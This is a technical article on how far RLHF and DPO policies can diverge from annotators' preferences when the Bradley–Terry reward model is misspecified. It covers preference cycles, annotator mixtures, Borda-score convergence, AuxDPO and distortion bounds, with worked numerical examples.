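# How far a policy can stray from annotators' preferences when the Bradley–Terry reward model is wrong

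## How a reward is fitted to comparisons, and how to score the resulting policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write down a rule for good answers. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a numerical score (the reward) to them, and train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. To fit the reward, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a single number and assumes that the difference between two answers' numbers determines how often people prefer one to the other.

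Real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The fitting procedure returns a reward whether or not any reward could have produced the data, and training then pushes the language model towards the responses that reward ranks highest. Mathematical work on how far this can take the model from what people want draws on statistics, econometrics and voting theory. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions made about the annotators (the people who make the comparisons) and on what counts as a good outcome.

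### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up one data point.

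*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations to get the reference policy, π_ref. (A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so any language model is one.) They then sample pairs of responses from π_ref and ask annotators which response in each pair they prefer. The distribution that the compared responses are drawn from is called the comparison distribution, μ. In this pipeline μ is the same as π_ref, but the two may differ when developers reuse a public dataset.

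Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write p(y beats y') for the win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y'. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that there is a reward r with

p(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

At a reward gap of 0, y wins 50% of the time; at a gap of 1, 73%; and at a gap of 4, 98%. To fit r, the developer picks the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximizing the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. If one response beats another in 73 comparisons out of 100, and there is nothing else to fit, the fitted gap is log(73/27), or about 1. The likelihood depends only on reward gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. In practice, r is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

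The developer then trains a new policy π to maximize

E[r(y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those draws. It measures in nats how far π has moved from the reference policy, and λ is the price per nat. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from responses like those in the data, and its scores elsewhere deserve less trust.

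This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z, the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. For any policy, the objective equals λ·log Z minus λ times the KL divergence from that policy to the one in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the formula gives the unique best policy.

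Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With λ = 1, the probability of the higher-reward response rises from 50% to 73%, and the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is 0.11 nats. With λ = 0.25, the probability rises to 98% and the divergence is 0.60 nats. A small λ thus turns a modest difference in reward into near-certainty, whether or not the difference is correct.

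Actual training, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, only approximates this solution, but the theory mostly assumes training reaches it exactly. Some authors cap the KL divergence, while others penalize it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove the two versions equivalent: a policy is optimal for some penalty weight if and only if it is optimal for some cap. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, solves the formula above for r and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it doesn't solve the problem when that assumption is wrong. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer and supply the reward, but Liu and colleagues note that comparisons remain necessary for qualities such as helpfulness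 and tone.

### Three ways in which no reward fits

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if y beats y' with probability p, the odds p/(1 − p) equal exp(r(y) − r(y')). The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must therefore equal the odds of a over c. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows more generally that some reward reproduces all the win rates if and only if the odds for every compared pair have the form h(y)/h(y') for one positive function h. The reward is then log h. Two responses always satisfy this condition if each sometimes beats the other, but three can violate it.

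Annotators' average preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three annotators, who rank three responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. For an annotator drawn at random, a beats b with probability 2/3, b beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats a with probability 2/3. A reward that matched these preferences would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

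Averaging over annotators can produce win rates that no Bradley–Terry model fits, even when they contain no cycle. Suppose every annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly, but their utilities differ. For half of them, a's utility exceeds b's by log 9, and b's exceeds c's by the same amount, so a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time, and a beats c 98.8% of the time. The other half are indifferent and flip a coin. The averaged win rates are 70%, 70% and 74.4%. The first two each correspond to odds of 7/3, and Bradley–Terry multiplies these to give odds of 49/9 that a beats c, or a win rate of 84.5%. No reward can therefore produce all three averaged rates. The annotators differ only in how much they care, and none ranks the responses in the opposite order. The mismatch arises because an average of logistic curves is not, in general, a logistic curve.

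Much of the literature focuses on this mixed population. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, an annotator with utility u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, prefers y to y' with probability σ(β·(u(y) − u(y'))). The factor β measures how decisive the annotators are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a large β they nearly always pick the response they like better. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to all the annotators, so it optimizes for a "mythical" user who may resemble none of them.

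Such mixtures can also arise when annotators follow different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the pooled data has no input indicating which standard applied.

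The remaining failure can occur with a single annotator, who may have a utility function but choose according to a curve that is not logistic. An annotator can be modeled as adding a random error to the utility of each response and picking the larger total. Bradley–Terry is the case where the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. If the errors are Gaussian, scaled so that their difference has standard deviation 1, and successive utilities are one unit apart, then a beats b 84.1% of the time, b beats c equally often, and a beats c 97.7% of the time. Given the first two rates, the logistic curve would require 96.6% for the third. Careless clicking produces a larger discrepancy. If an annotator follows Bradley–Terry with the gaps of log 9 used above but clicks at random one time in ten, the win rates are 86%, 86% and 93.9%, and the logistic curve would require 97.4% for the last.

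A wrong curve is arguably the mildest of these failures. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, a fit with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward still ranks responses by their average utility. But the gaps between rewards come out the wrong size, and the policy formula exponentiates those gaps. Kallus (2025) therefore warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong curve can bias the rewards and misalign the policy, and treats the curve as unknown. The analysis in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also leaves the curve unspecified, assuming only that a higher reward makes a preference more likely.

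These cases are all called misspecification, meaning that no reward the learner can represent gives the true win rates. The term also covers a more ordinary case, in which a suitable reward exists but the learner's network cannot express it.

### Choosing a yardstick

When Bradley–Terry holds, we can judge the trained policy by the reward that generated the comparisons. Under misspecification, there may be no such reward. None exists for the cycle of three annotators, so the fitted reward's distance from a "true reward" is undefined there. Bounding the damage therefore requires first choosing how to measure it.

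The score should measure the policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model matters only through the policy trained against it, and that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. Three measures recur in the literature.

Regret on average utility starts from the assumption that each annotator has a utility for each response. Average over annotators, then over the responses that the policy produces, and call the result AvgUtil(π). Then

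regret = (highest AvgUtil of any allowed policy) − AvgUtil(π).

"Allowed" usually means no further from π_ref than the trained policy, since otherwise regret would also count the developer's deliberate caution. This measure assumes that utilities exist and that one person's units are comparable with another's. It also assumes that the average is the right target, which is a value judgement. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities, a measure that favours equality, is higher for the first.

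Distortion replaces the difference with a ratio and takes the worst case:

distortion = the largest possible value of (highest AvgUtil of any allowed policy) / AvgUtil(π).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that the policy can achieve as little as a fifth of the best available average utility. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over populations, reference policies and KL budgets, whereas Halpern and colleagues fix the observed win rates and vary only the populations that could have produced them. Unlike regret, which is a difference, distortion is a ratio and so needs a meaningful zero point for utility. For example, average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2, but adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for every response lowers the ratio to about 1.17 and leaves the regret at 0.1.

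The win rate against a rival policy asks for much less. Draw one response from π and one from the rival, and compute the probability that a random annotator prefers the response from π. There is no need for utilities, common units or a zero. The price is that the score depends on the rival. In the cycle, the policy that always answers a wins 2/3 of the time against "always b" and only 1/3 of the time against "always c", so no answer is best until somebody names the opponent. (Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues, looks for the policy whose win rate against its toughest rival is as high as possible.)

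A policy can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of users get a utility of 0.1 from the other content and none from the grant information, while 20% get 1 from the grant information and none from the other content. If users always choose what they like better, a policy that never mentions the grant wins 80% of comparisons against one that always does. But its average utility is 0.08, against 0.20 for the other policy, which gives a regret of 0.12 and a utility ratio of 2.5.

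Regret and the utility ratio cannot disagree in this way about two policies for one population, because both depend only on average utility. They can disagree when the policies are for different populations. A policy that gets 0.001 where 0.01 was available has a ratio of 10 and a regret of 0.009, while one that gets 0.5 where 1 was available has a ratio of 2 and a regret of 0.5. A large worst-case distortion may therefore come from a population in which very little utility was at stake, as in some of the constructions of Gölz and colleagues.

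Expected reward and win rate can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is right. Munos and colleagues take three responses *a*, *b* and *c* with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and win rates that follow the model exactly. They allow only policies that make *a* twice as likely as *b*. The policy that answers *a* two-thirds of the time and *b* one-third has the highest expected reward, 0.73. Always answering *c* earns only 0.69, but beats that policy with probability 50/99. The margin is tiny and the restriction is artificial, but a strong KL penalty can impose a similar restriction.

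### What unlimited data does not cure

A trained policy falls short of the best one for two reasons that behave very differently. Let π_n be the policy after n comparisons and π_∞ the policy that the same method would reach with unlimited comparisons. On average utility,

regret of π_n = (best − AvgUtil(π_∞)) + (AvgUtil(π_∞) − AvgUtil(π_n)).

More annotation shrinks the second bracket, which is sampling error, but not the first, which does not contain n. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how fast the sampling error shrinks depends on how clear-cut the comparisons are and how well they link the responses to one another.

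In the population that was half decided and half indifferent, the true win rates are 70%, 70% and 74.4%. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit converges to the nearest set of win rates that some reward can produce, which is 65.7%, 65.7% and 78.7%. Each is off by more than 4 percentage points. With 100 comparisons per pair, an estimate of a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so this misfit can't be distinguished from noise. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.46 points, and the misfit is about nine times as large. Fitting to a million more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong win rates.

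Only the bounds on the first bracket therefore matter for misspecification. Gölz and colleagues define distortion in the limit of infinitely many comparisons and report the finite-sample error as a separate term. Replacing Bradley–Terry with a better model would not always bring the first bracket to zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic learning rule can recover the ranking by average utility in every population, even from unlimited comparisons.

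## What the Bradley–Terry fit returns when no reward explains the comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues prove in what sense the Bradley–Terry fit converges to the "nearest" win rates that a reward can produce. Take one pair of responses with true win rate p, and suppose a candidate reward implies a win rate of q. The average loss on a comparison of this pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

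where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence of that coin from one that lands heads with probability q. The reward affects only q, so H(p) is a constant. Averaging over the dataset gives

loss(r) = constant + average of KL(true win rate ‖ fitted win rate) over the compared pairs.

Maximizing the likelihood therefore minimizes the average divergence, which statisticians call a projection. If some reward reproduces the true win rates, the divergence falls to zero and the fit recovers those rates on every compared pair. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators saw, because pairs that come up often count for more in the average.

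In the earlier population, which was half decided and half indifferent, the true win rates were 70%, 70% and 74.4%, and sampling all pairs equally gave fitted rates of 65.7%, 65.7% and 78.7%. If annotators with the same preferences compare a with c only a tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the fitted rates become 69.1%, 69.1% and 83.3%. The fit is then almost right on the common pairs but 9 points too high on the rare one.

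### When some reward fits exactly

The condition for an exact fit, odds of the form h(y)/h(y') for every compared pair, is hard to check directly on a large dataset, so Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on how the data arise. Suppose that for each prompt the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋. The odds of y over y' are then p₊(y)·p₋(y') / (p₊(y')·p₋(y)), which has the required form, and the reward is

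r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

Conversely, for any win rates that follow Bradley–Terry, some pair of distributions would generate them in this way. A developer meets the condition by construction if they pair a strong model's outputs with a weak model's and label the strong model's output as the winner. They probably don't meet it if they write each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then related.

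If winners and losers are independent, some reward fits the comparisons exactly, but such a reward can also exist when they are not independent. In the standard pipeline, they are dependent even when annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly, because a very good response that lost probably lost to a better one. An exact fit also doesn't show that the reward measures people's preferences. With the strong and weak models, the reward measures how much likelier the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, whether or not people would prefer that response.

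### A cycle of strong preferences

Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. No reward fits this cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the mismatch by adding up the log-odds around the loop. The sum would be zero under any reward, but here it is 3·log 9, or about 6.6.

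To find what the fit returns instead, differentiate the loss. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to r(y) is q − p, the fitted win rate of y minus its true win rate. At the minimum these differences balance out for every response. Writing w(y, y') for the share of comparisons that pit y against y', and summing over rivals y',

Σ w(y, y')·σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ w(y, y')·p(y beats y').

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the fitted model predicts y will win, and the right side is the share y actually wins. So the fit matches every response's total wins, but it may be wrong about which other responses each one beats. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise win rates, and the fit matches only 16 totals.

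If annotators see the three pairs of the cycle equally often, each response wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, so it wins half overall. Three equal rewards satisfy the condition, whatever their shared value, and because the loss is convex, there is no other solution. The fitted model predicts 50% for every comparison, as it would if annotators chose at random. Its excess loss is 0.37 nats per comparison. Training on this reward leaves the reference policy unchanged, even though preferences are nearly unanimous on every pair.

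Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on a synthetic problem with 16 responses and a true reward between −1 and 1. They generated one dataset that followed Bradley–Terry. For a second, they shifted wins around loops of three responses, which changed the individual win rates but not each response's total, so both datasets have the same best-fitting reward. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to that best fit in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.098 on the Bradley–Terry data and 0.073 on the cyclic data. But the learned reward predicted win probabilities less accurately on the cyclic data, with a mean error of 0.066 compared with 0.028 on the Bradley–Terry data.

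Dong and colleagues ask whether a richer reward model helps. They split the excess loss into embedding loss, which arises when the network represents different responses identically, and agreement cost, which arises from preferences that no reward can reconcile. If the network represents A and C identically, it must give them the same reward. On average, A and C beat B half the time, so the best fit again gives all three responses equal rewards, and the whole 0.37 nats is embedding loss. If the network represents all three differently, the same 0.37 nats is agreement cost.

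Their lower bound on the agreement cost is (1/18)·E[κ·S²], for three responses drawn independently from μ. S is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. The bound assumes that the fitted win rates are no more extreme than the win rates being fitted. For the 90% cycle with μ uniform, the bound is 0.048 nats and the actual cost is 0.245. (The actual cost is two-thirds of 0.37 because a third of the independent draws pair a response with itself and contribute zero.) The bound is positive, so it correctly detects the cycle, but it is only about a fifth of the actual cost.

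In experiments on synthetic and real preferences, Dong and colleagues often found that total loss was lowest at an intermediate size of representation. But with an unrestricted scoring layer, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise as the representation gets richer, because the reward does not have to depend on the extra distinctions. Any observed rise presumably comes from limited data, imperfect training or a restricted scoring layer.

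### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda score

The condition on total wins becomes more informative when the developer draws both responses independently from μ. The share of comparisons between y and y' is then proportional to μ(y)·μ(y'). Dividing both sides by μ(y) gives

Σ μ(y')·σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ μ(y')·p(y beats y').

The right side is the Borda score of y, its average win rate against rivals drawn from μ. A response drawn against itself counts as half a win on both sides of the equation. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

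Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for pairs drawn uniformly. Their version includes a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists even if some response always wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem without the penalty. The derivation needs the two draws to be independent, and Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to correlated draws. Without independence, different responses are compared with different sets of alternatives, so a good response compared only with excellent ones may lose most of its comparisons and still deserve a high reward.

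If annotators always choose the response they like better, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across their individual rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, response t has utility t for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it has utility 2t for half the annotators and 0 for the other half, so its average utility is still t. Response 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, compared with 0.89 for response 0.79. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score rather than the average utility.

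The fitted ranking can be wrong even without a cycle, and even when majorities and average utility agree on the order. In another of their examples, response D has a utility of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Response E has a utility of 3 for 90% of them and 1 for the remaining 10%, all of whom get 0 from D. Response F has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6 for D, 2.8 for E and 2 for F. D beats each of the others 60% of the time, and E beats F 90% of the time. With uniform sampling, the Borda scores are 0.57 for D, 0.60 for E and 0.33 for F, so the fit ranks E first. A fully optimized policy would then have an average utility of 2.8, when always choosing D would give 6.

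F is the worst of the three on average, yet its share of μ determines the order of the other two. D comes first if F makes up less than a quarter of μ, and E comes first if it makes up more. Annotators could exploit this, since D would move into first place if slightly more than one in six of its supporters falsely reported preferring F to E.

### From the fitted rewards to a policy

In the cycle of A, B and C, uneven sampling breaks the three-way tie. Let μ put probability 8/17 on A, 8/17 on B and 1/17 on C. Among comparisons of different responses, the pairs AB, BC and CA then occur in the ratio 8:1:1. C wins half its comparisons, which places its reward midway between the other two. Setting r(C) = 0, r(A) = x and r(B) = −x, the condition for A becomes

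8·σ(2x) + σ(x) = 8·0.9 + 0.1 = 7.3,

and the solution is x = 0.78.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| B over C | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| C over A | 10% | 90% | 31% |

The fit is roughly right about the common pair and has the direction of the other two wrong. Moving the heavy weight to BC would put B on top, and moving it to CA would put C on top. The annotators' preferences are the same in every case, so the sampling alone determines the winner. (Some methods deliberately reweight the loss for this reason.)

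A fully optimized policy always answers A, so it loses to C 90% of the time. With a penalty, the policy loses to C less often, but still most of the time. With λ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy answers A 80% of the time, C 17% and B 3%, at a KL divergence of 0.50 nats. Against a rival that always answers C, it wins only about 19% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy. Against responses drawn from μ, however, it wins 63% of the time, up from 50%, so a developer who evaluated it on responses like those in the dataset would see a clear improvement.

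The Borda score averages exactly 1/2 over responses drawn from μ, because every win for one response is a loss for another. The top response therefore scores at least 1/2, as Gölz and colleagues note in their analysis of that response's average utility. Similarly, the penalized policy's win rate against μ is never below the reference policy's, because the penalized policy shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards, and hence higher Borda scores. Both guarantees assume independent draws, unlimited data and a reward that can take any value on each response.

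There is no such floor against an arbitrary rival. If we keep the same sampling and replace the 90% in the cycle with any win rate q above one half, A still has the highest Borda score but loses to C with probability q, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. This happens because μ rarely produces C, so comparisons with C carry little weight in the fit.

### Direct preference optimization with a limited policy

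In direct preference optimization (DPO), every policy π implies a reward, λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the policy can take any form, the implied rewards include every possible reward up to a constant. DPO then gives the same result as RLHF, and the Borda ranking applies to it too. Gölz and colleagues confirm that the two methods match for mixed populations. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implied rewards form a much smaller family.

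Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO projects onto this smaller family, again weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They assume that annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly, that data are unlimited and that training finds the true minimum, so any failure must come from the policy's limited form.

Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. The reference policy, θ = 0, makes all three equally likely and has an average reward of 1. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are −λθ for best, λθ for middle and 0 for worst. Best and middle should both score above worst, but in this policy family raising the implied reward of one lowers that of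 the other.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between middle and worst. To match them, DPO needs λθ = 1. With λ = 1, the policy gives middle 67% of the time, worst 24% and best 9%. Middle is now more likely than best, despite its lower true reward, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. With the correct reward, the same one-parameter policy and the same λ, two-stage RLHF would set θ close to −1, which gives best 66% of the time and raises the average reward to 1.42. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward cannot end up below the reference policy's average reward, because it can always keep θ = 0. DPO has no such guarantee, because the policy's limits distort the reward it fits as well as restricting the responses it can give.

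Gopalan and colleagues describe the pair counts in this example as highly imbalanced, but a milder imbalance is enough to cause the reversal. Setting the derivative of the loss at θ = 0 to zero gives the threshold. If the best–middle and best–worst pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once middle–worst comparisons are more than about 3.65 times as common as either. With equal counts for all three pairs, it moves in the right direction. The failure occurs despite good coverage, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

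Their proposed repair, AuxDPO, starts from the observation that some differences in reward have no effect on a limited policy. In the example, the policy can only trade best against middle, so adding the same amount to both rewards gives it no reason to move. The true rewards for best, middle and worst split into two parts:

(2, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can represent only the first part. Ordinary DPO has no separate parameters for the second part, so it distorts θ. AuxDPO adds a free parameter to the implied reward of each response in the dataset and fits these parameters together with the policy. A penalty keeps them uncorrelated, under the reference policy, with any direction in which the policy's log-probabilities can move. The added parameters account for the second part, and θ is −0.5/λ regardless of the pair counts.

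Gopalan and colleagues prove that this matches the two-stage solution to within any chosen error if λ is large enough. The guarantee is local, since a large λ keeps the policy near the reference. At λ = 1 in the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the true optimum is about −1. Its average reward is 1.20, compared with 0.85 for DPO and 1.42 at the optimum.

They also tested AuxDPO on three small language models, training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and measuring how often each model scored the preferred response in RewardBench 2 above the rejected one. Relative to the untrained models, DPO raised accuracy by 14% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and lowered it by 8% for Qwen3 0.6B. AuxDPO raised it by 32%, 43% and 18% on the same three models, in that order. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all the other comparisons on these models, though another variant, IPO, did better than both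 in one of them. The gains fit the theory, but they do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results, because accuracy does not measure how far the true reward lay from the policy's family.

AuxDPO addresses only the limits of the policy. When the annotators' preferences form a cycle, its extra variables can at best reproduce the fit of an unrestricted reward model, which still ranks A above C under 8:1:1 sampling.

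## What comparisons cannot reveal, even in unlimited number

With unlimited data, the reward fit depends only on the win rates and on how often each pair is compared. Two situations where these are the same lead to the same trained policy. This does no harm if the same policy is best in both situations, but sometimes the best policies differ, and more annotation of the same kind cannot show which one to choose.

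### The constant and the scale

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant c added to the reward of every response to a prompt. This constant doesn't affect the policy, because the factor exp(c/λ) multiplies both the numerator and Z in the policy formula, and cancels. The constant can even differ between prompts, since a policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

The scale of the reward causes more trouble. If all annotators share the same utility u and decisiveness β, the fit returns βu plus a constant. A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 and a utility gap of 0.2 with β = 5 both give a win rate of 73%. The ranking of responses is the same either way, but the meaning of the KL penalty is not. Maximizing E[βu] − λ·KL amounts to maximizing

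E[u] − (λ/β)·KL,

so a developer who sets λ = 1 charges 1 unit of utility per nat in one case and 0.2 in the other. A cap on the KL divergence avoids part of the problem, because u and βu have the same best policy under any given cap. The developer still can't work out whether the gain in utility justifies the distance.

Annotators' decisiveness, β, may also vary between prompts. Suppose that on each of two prompts, one response is better than the other by 0.5, but β is 2 on the first prompt and 8 on the second, perhaps because the second is easier to judge. The fitted reward gaps are then 1 and 4. With λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 98% on the second, although the difference in quality is the same.

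*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has a Gaussian utility with its own mean and standard deviation. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every win rate unchanged. The paper proposes also asking annotators whether each response clears two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears them 84.1% and 15.9% of the time, they lie one standard deviation below and above its mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. This method works only if the utilities are Gaussian, and it requires the kind of absolute judgement that comparisons were meant to avoid.

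Comparisons reveal even less if the choice curve is unknown. Suppose a middling response beats a low one 60% of the time, a high one beats the middling one 70% of the time, and the high one beats the low one 80% of the time. Set the utilities of low and high to 0 and 1. The middling response could have utility 0.4, with a curve that passes through 60% at a gap of 0.4, 70% at 0.6 and 80% at 1. It could equally have utility 0.2, with a curve that passes through 60% at 0.2, 70% at 0.8 and 80% at 1. The comparisons still determine the order of the responses and the order of the gaps between them, but not the sizes of those gaps.

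The order of the responses is enough to find the best one when a policy can pick any single response, but it may not be enough to compare policies that mix responses. If the high response is worth 1 and the low one 0, a policy that gives the high response 30% of the time and the low one 70% averages 0.3. Always giving the middling response is better if that response is worth 0.4 and worse if it is worth 0.2. A KL penalty or an uncertain outcome can force this kind of choice. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that the optimal policy can be undetermined even when there are only two candidates for the curve relating reward differences to preference probabilities.

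They also show that comparisons suffice to find a near-optimal policy if the curve is known and its slope never falls below some α > 0. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/α². When a gap is large, the choice is nearly certain and carries little information about the gap's size. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so raising the largest gap from 1 to 5 multiplies 1/α² by nearly 900.

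### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare across the two pairs. The fit determines r(a) − r(b) and r(c) − r(d) but not the offset between the pairs. Let both gaps be 1, let the reference policy make all four responses equally likely, and set λ = 1. A reward model that scores the two pairs equally fits the data as well as one that scores c and d 4 points higher. The combined probability the policy gives c and d is 50% with the first reward model and 98% with the second.

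In practice, the offset depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalizes. A small penalty on large rewards would centre both pairs on zero, which amounts to assuming that they are equally good on average. Statistical papers usually avoid the problem by assumption. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026), for example, assumes that a chain of comparisons connects any two items, and suggests that choosing comparisons at random would produce such chains with high probability.

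One well-sampled pair linking two groups is enough to determine the reward offset between them, and under Bradley–Terry every such pair gives the same offset. When the model is misspecified, the offset depends on which pair is compared. In the earlier 90% cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward puts C last, 4.4 below A. If they compare only A with B and C with A, it puts C first, 2.2 above A. In each case a reward fits the data perfectly, so the misspecification can't be detected from the data.

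### Different populations, identical win rates

The failures so far come from an unknown curve or from missing comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that it can be impossible to determine average utility even if annotators together compare every pair, each annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and β is known. Their result assumes that each annotator makes a single comparison, and it holds for any learning rule, even with unlimited data.

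Take one special response a and m − 1 others. A minority of annotators get utility 1 from a and 0 from everything else. The majority get 0 from a and a small utility ε from each of the others. Any two of the others are equally good for everybody, so comparisons between them are coin flips. If the minority's share is q, then for any other response b,

p(a beats b) − 1/2 = q·(σ(β) − 1/2) − (1 − q)·(σ(βε) − 1/2).

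The right side is zero when

q = (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1).

With this share, every win rate is exactly 1/2. But the average utility of a is q, while that of each other response is ε(1 − q). Their ratio is

q / (ε(1 − q)) = (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (ε·(σ(β) − 1/2)).

As ε shrinks, σ(βε) − 1/2 approaches βε/4. Since σ(β) − 1/2 equals (1/2)(1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)), the ratio approaches

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

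At β = 5 this is 2.53. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the minority is 2.5% of the population and the average utilities are 0.0247 and 0.0098.

No rule can find a, because the data are independent fair coin flips whichever of the m responses is special. Every rule gives some response a probability of at most 1/m. If that response is the special one, the policy gets nearly all its utility from the inferior responses, and its distortion approaches the ratio above as m grows. At β = 5, this argument gives a lower bound on the distortion of 1.43 with two responses, 2.20 with ten and 2.50 with a hundred.

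Win rates under-represent strong preferences because the logistic curve bends. When ε = 0.01, a minority member's utility gap is 100 times a majority member's, but it moves the choice probability only 39 times as far from 1/2. If the curve were a straight line, we could read differences in average utility directly off the win rates, and the floor would be 1. At small β, the curve is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps.

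| Decisiveness β | How often an annotator picks utility 1 over utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion, many responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Halpern and colleagues argue that this floor, rather than a distortion of 1, is the right standard for judging a method on such data. (Nash learning reaches it and ordinary RLHF does not.)

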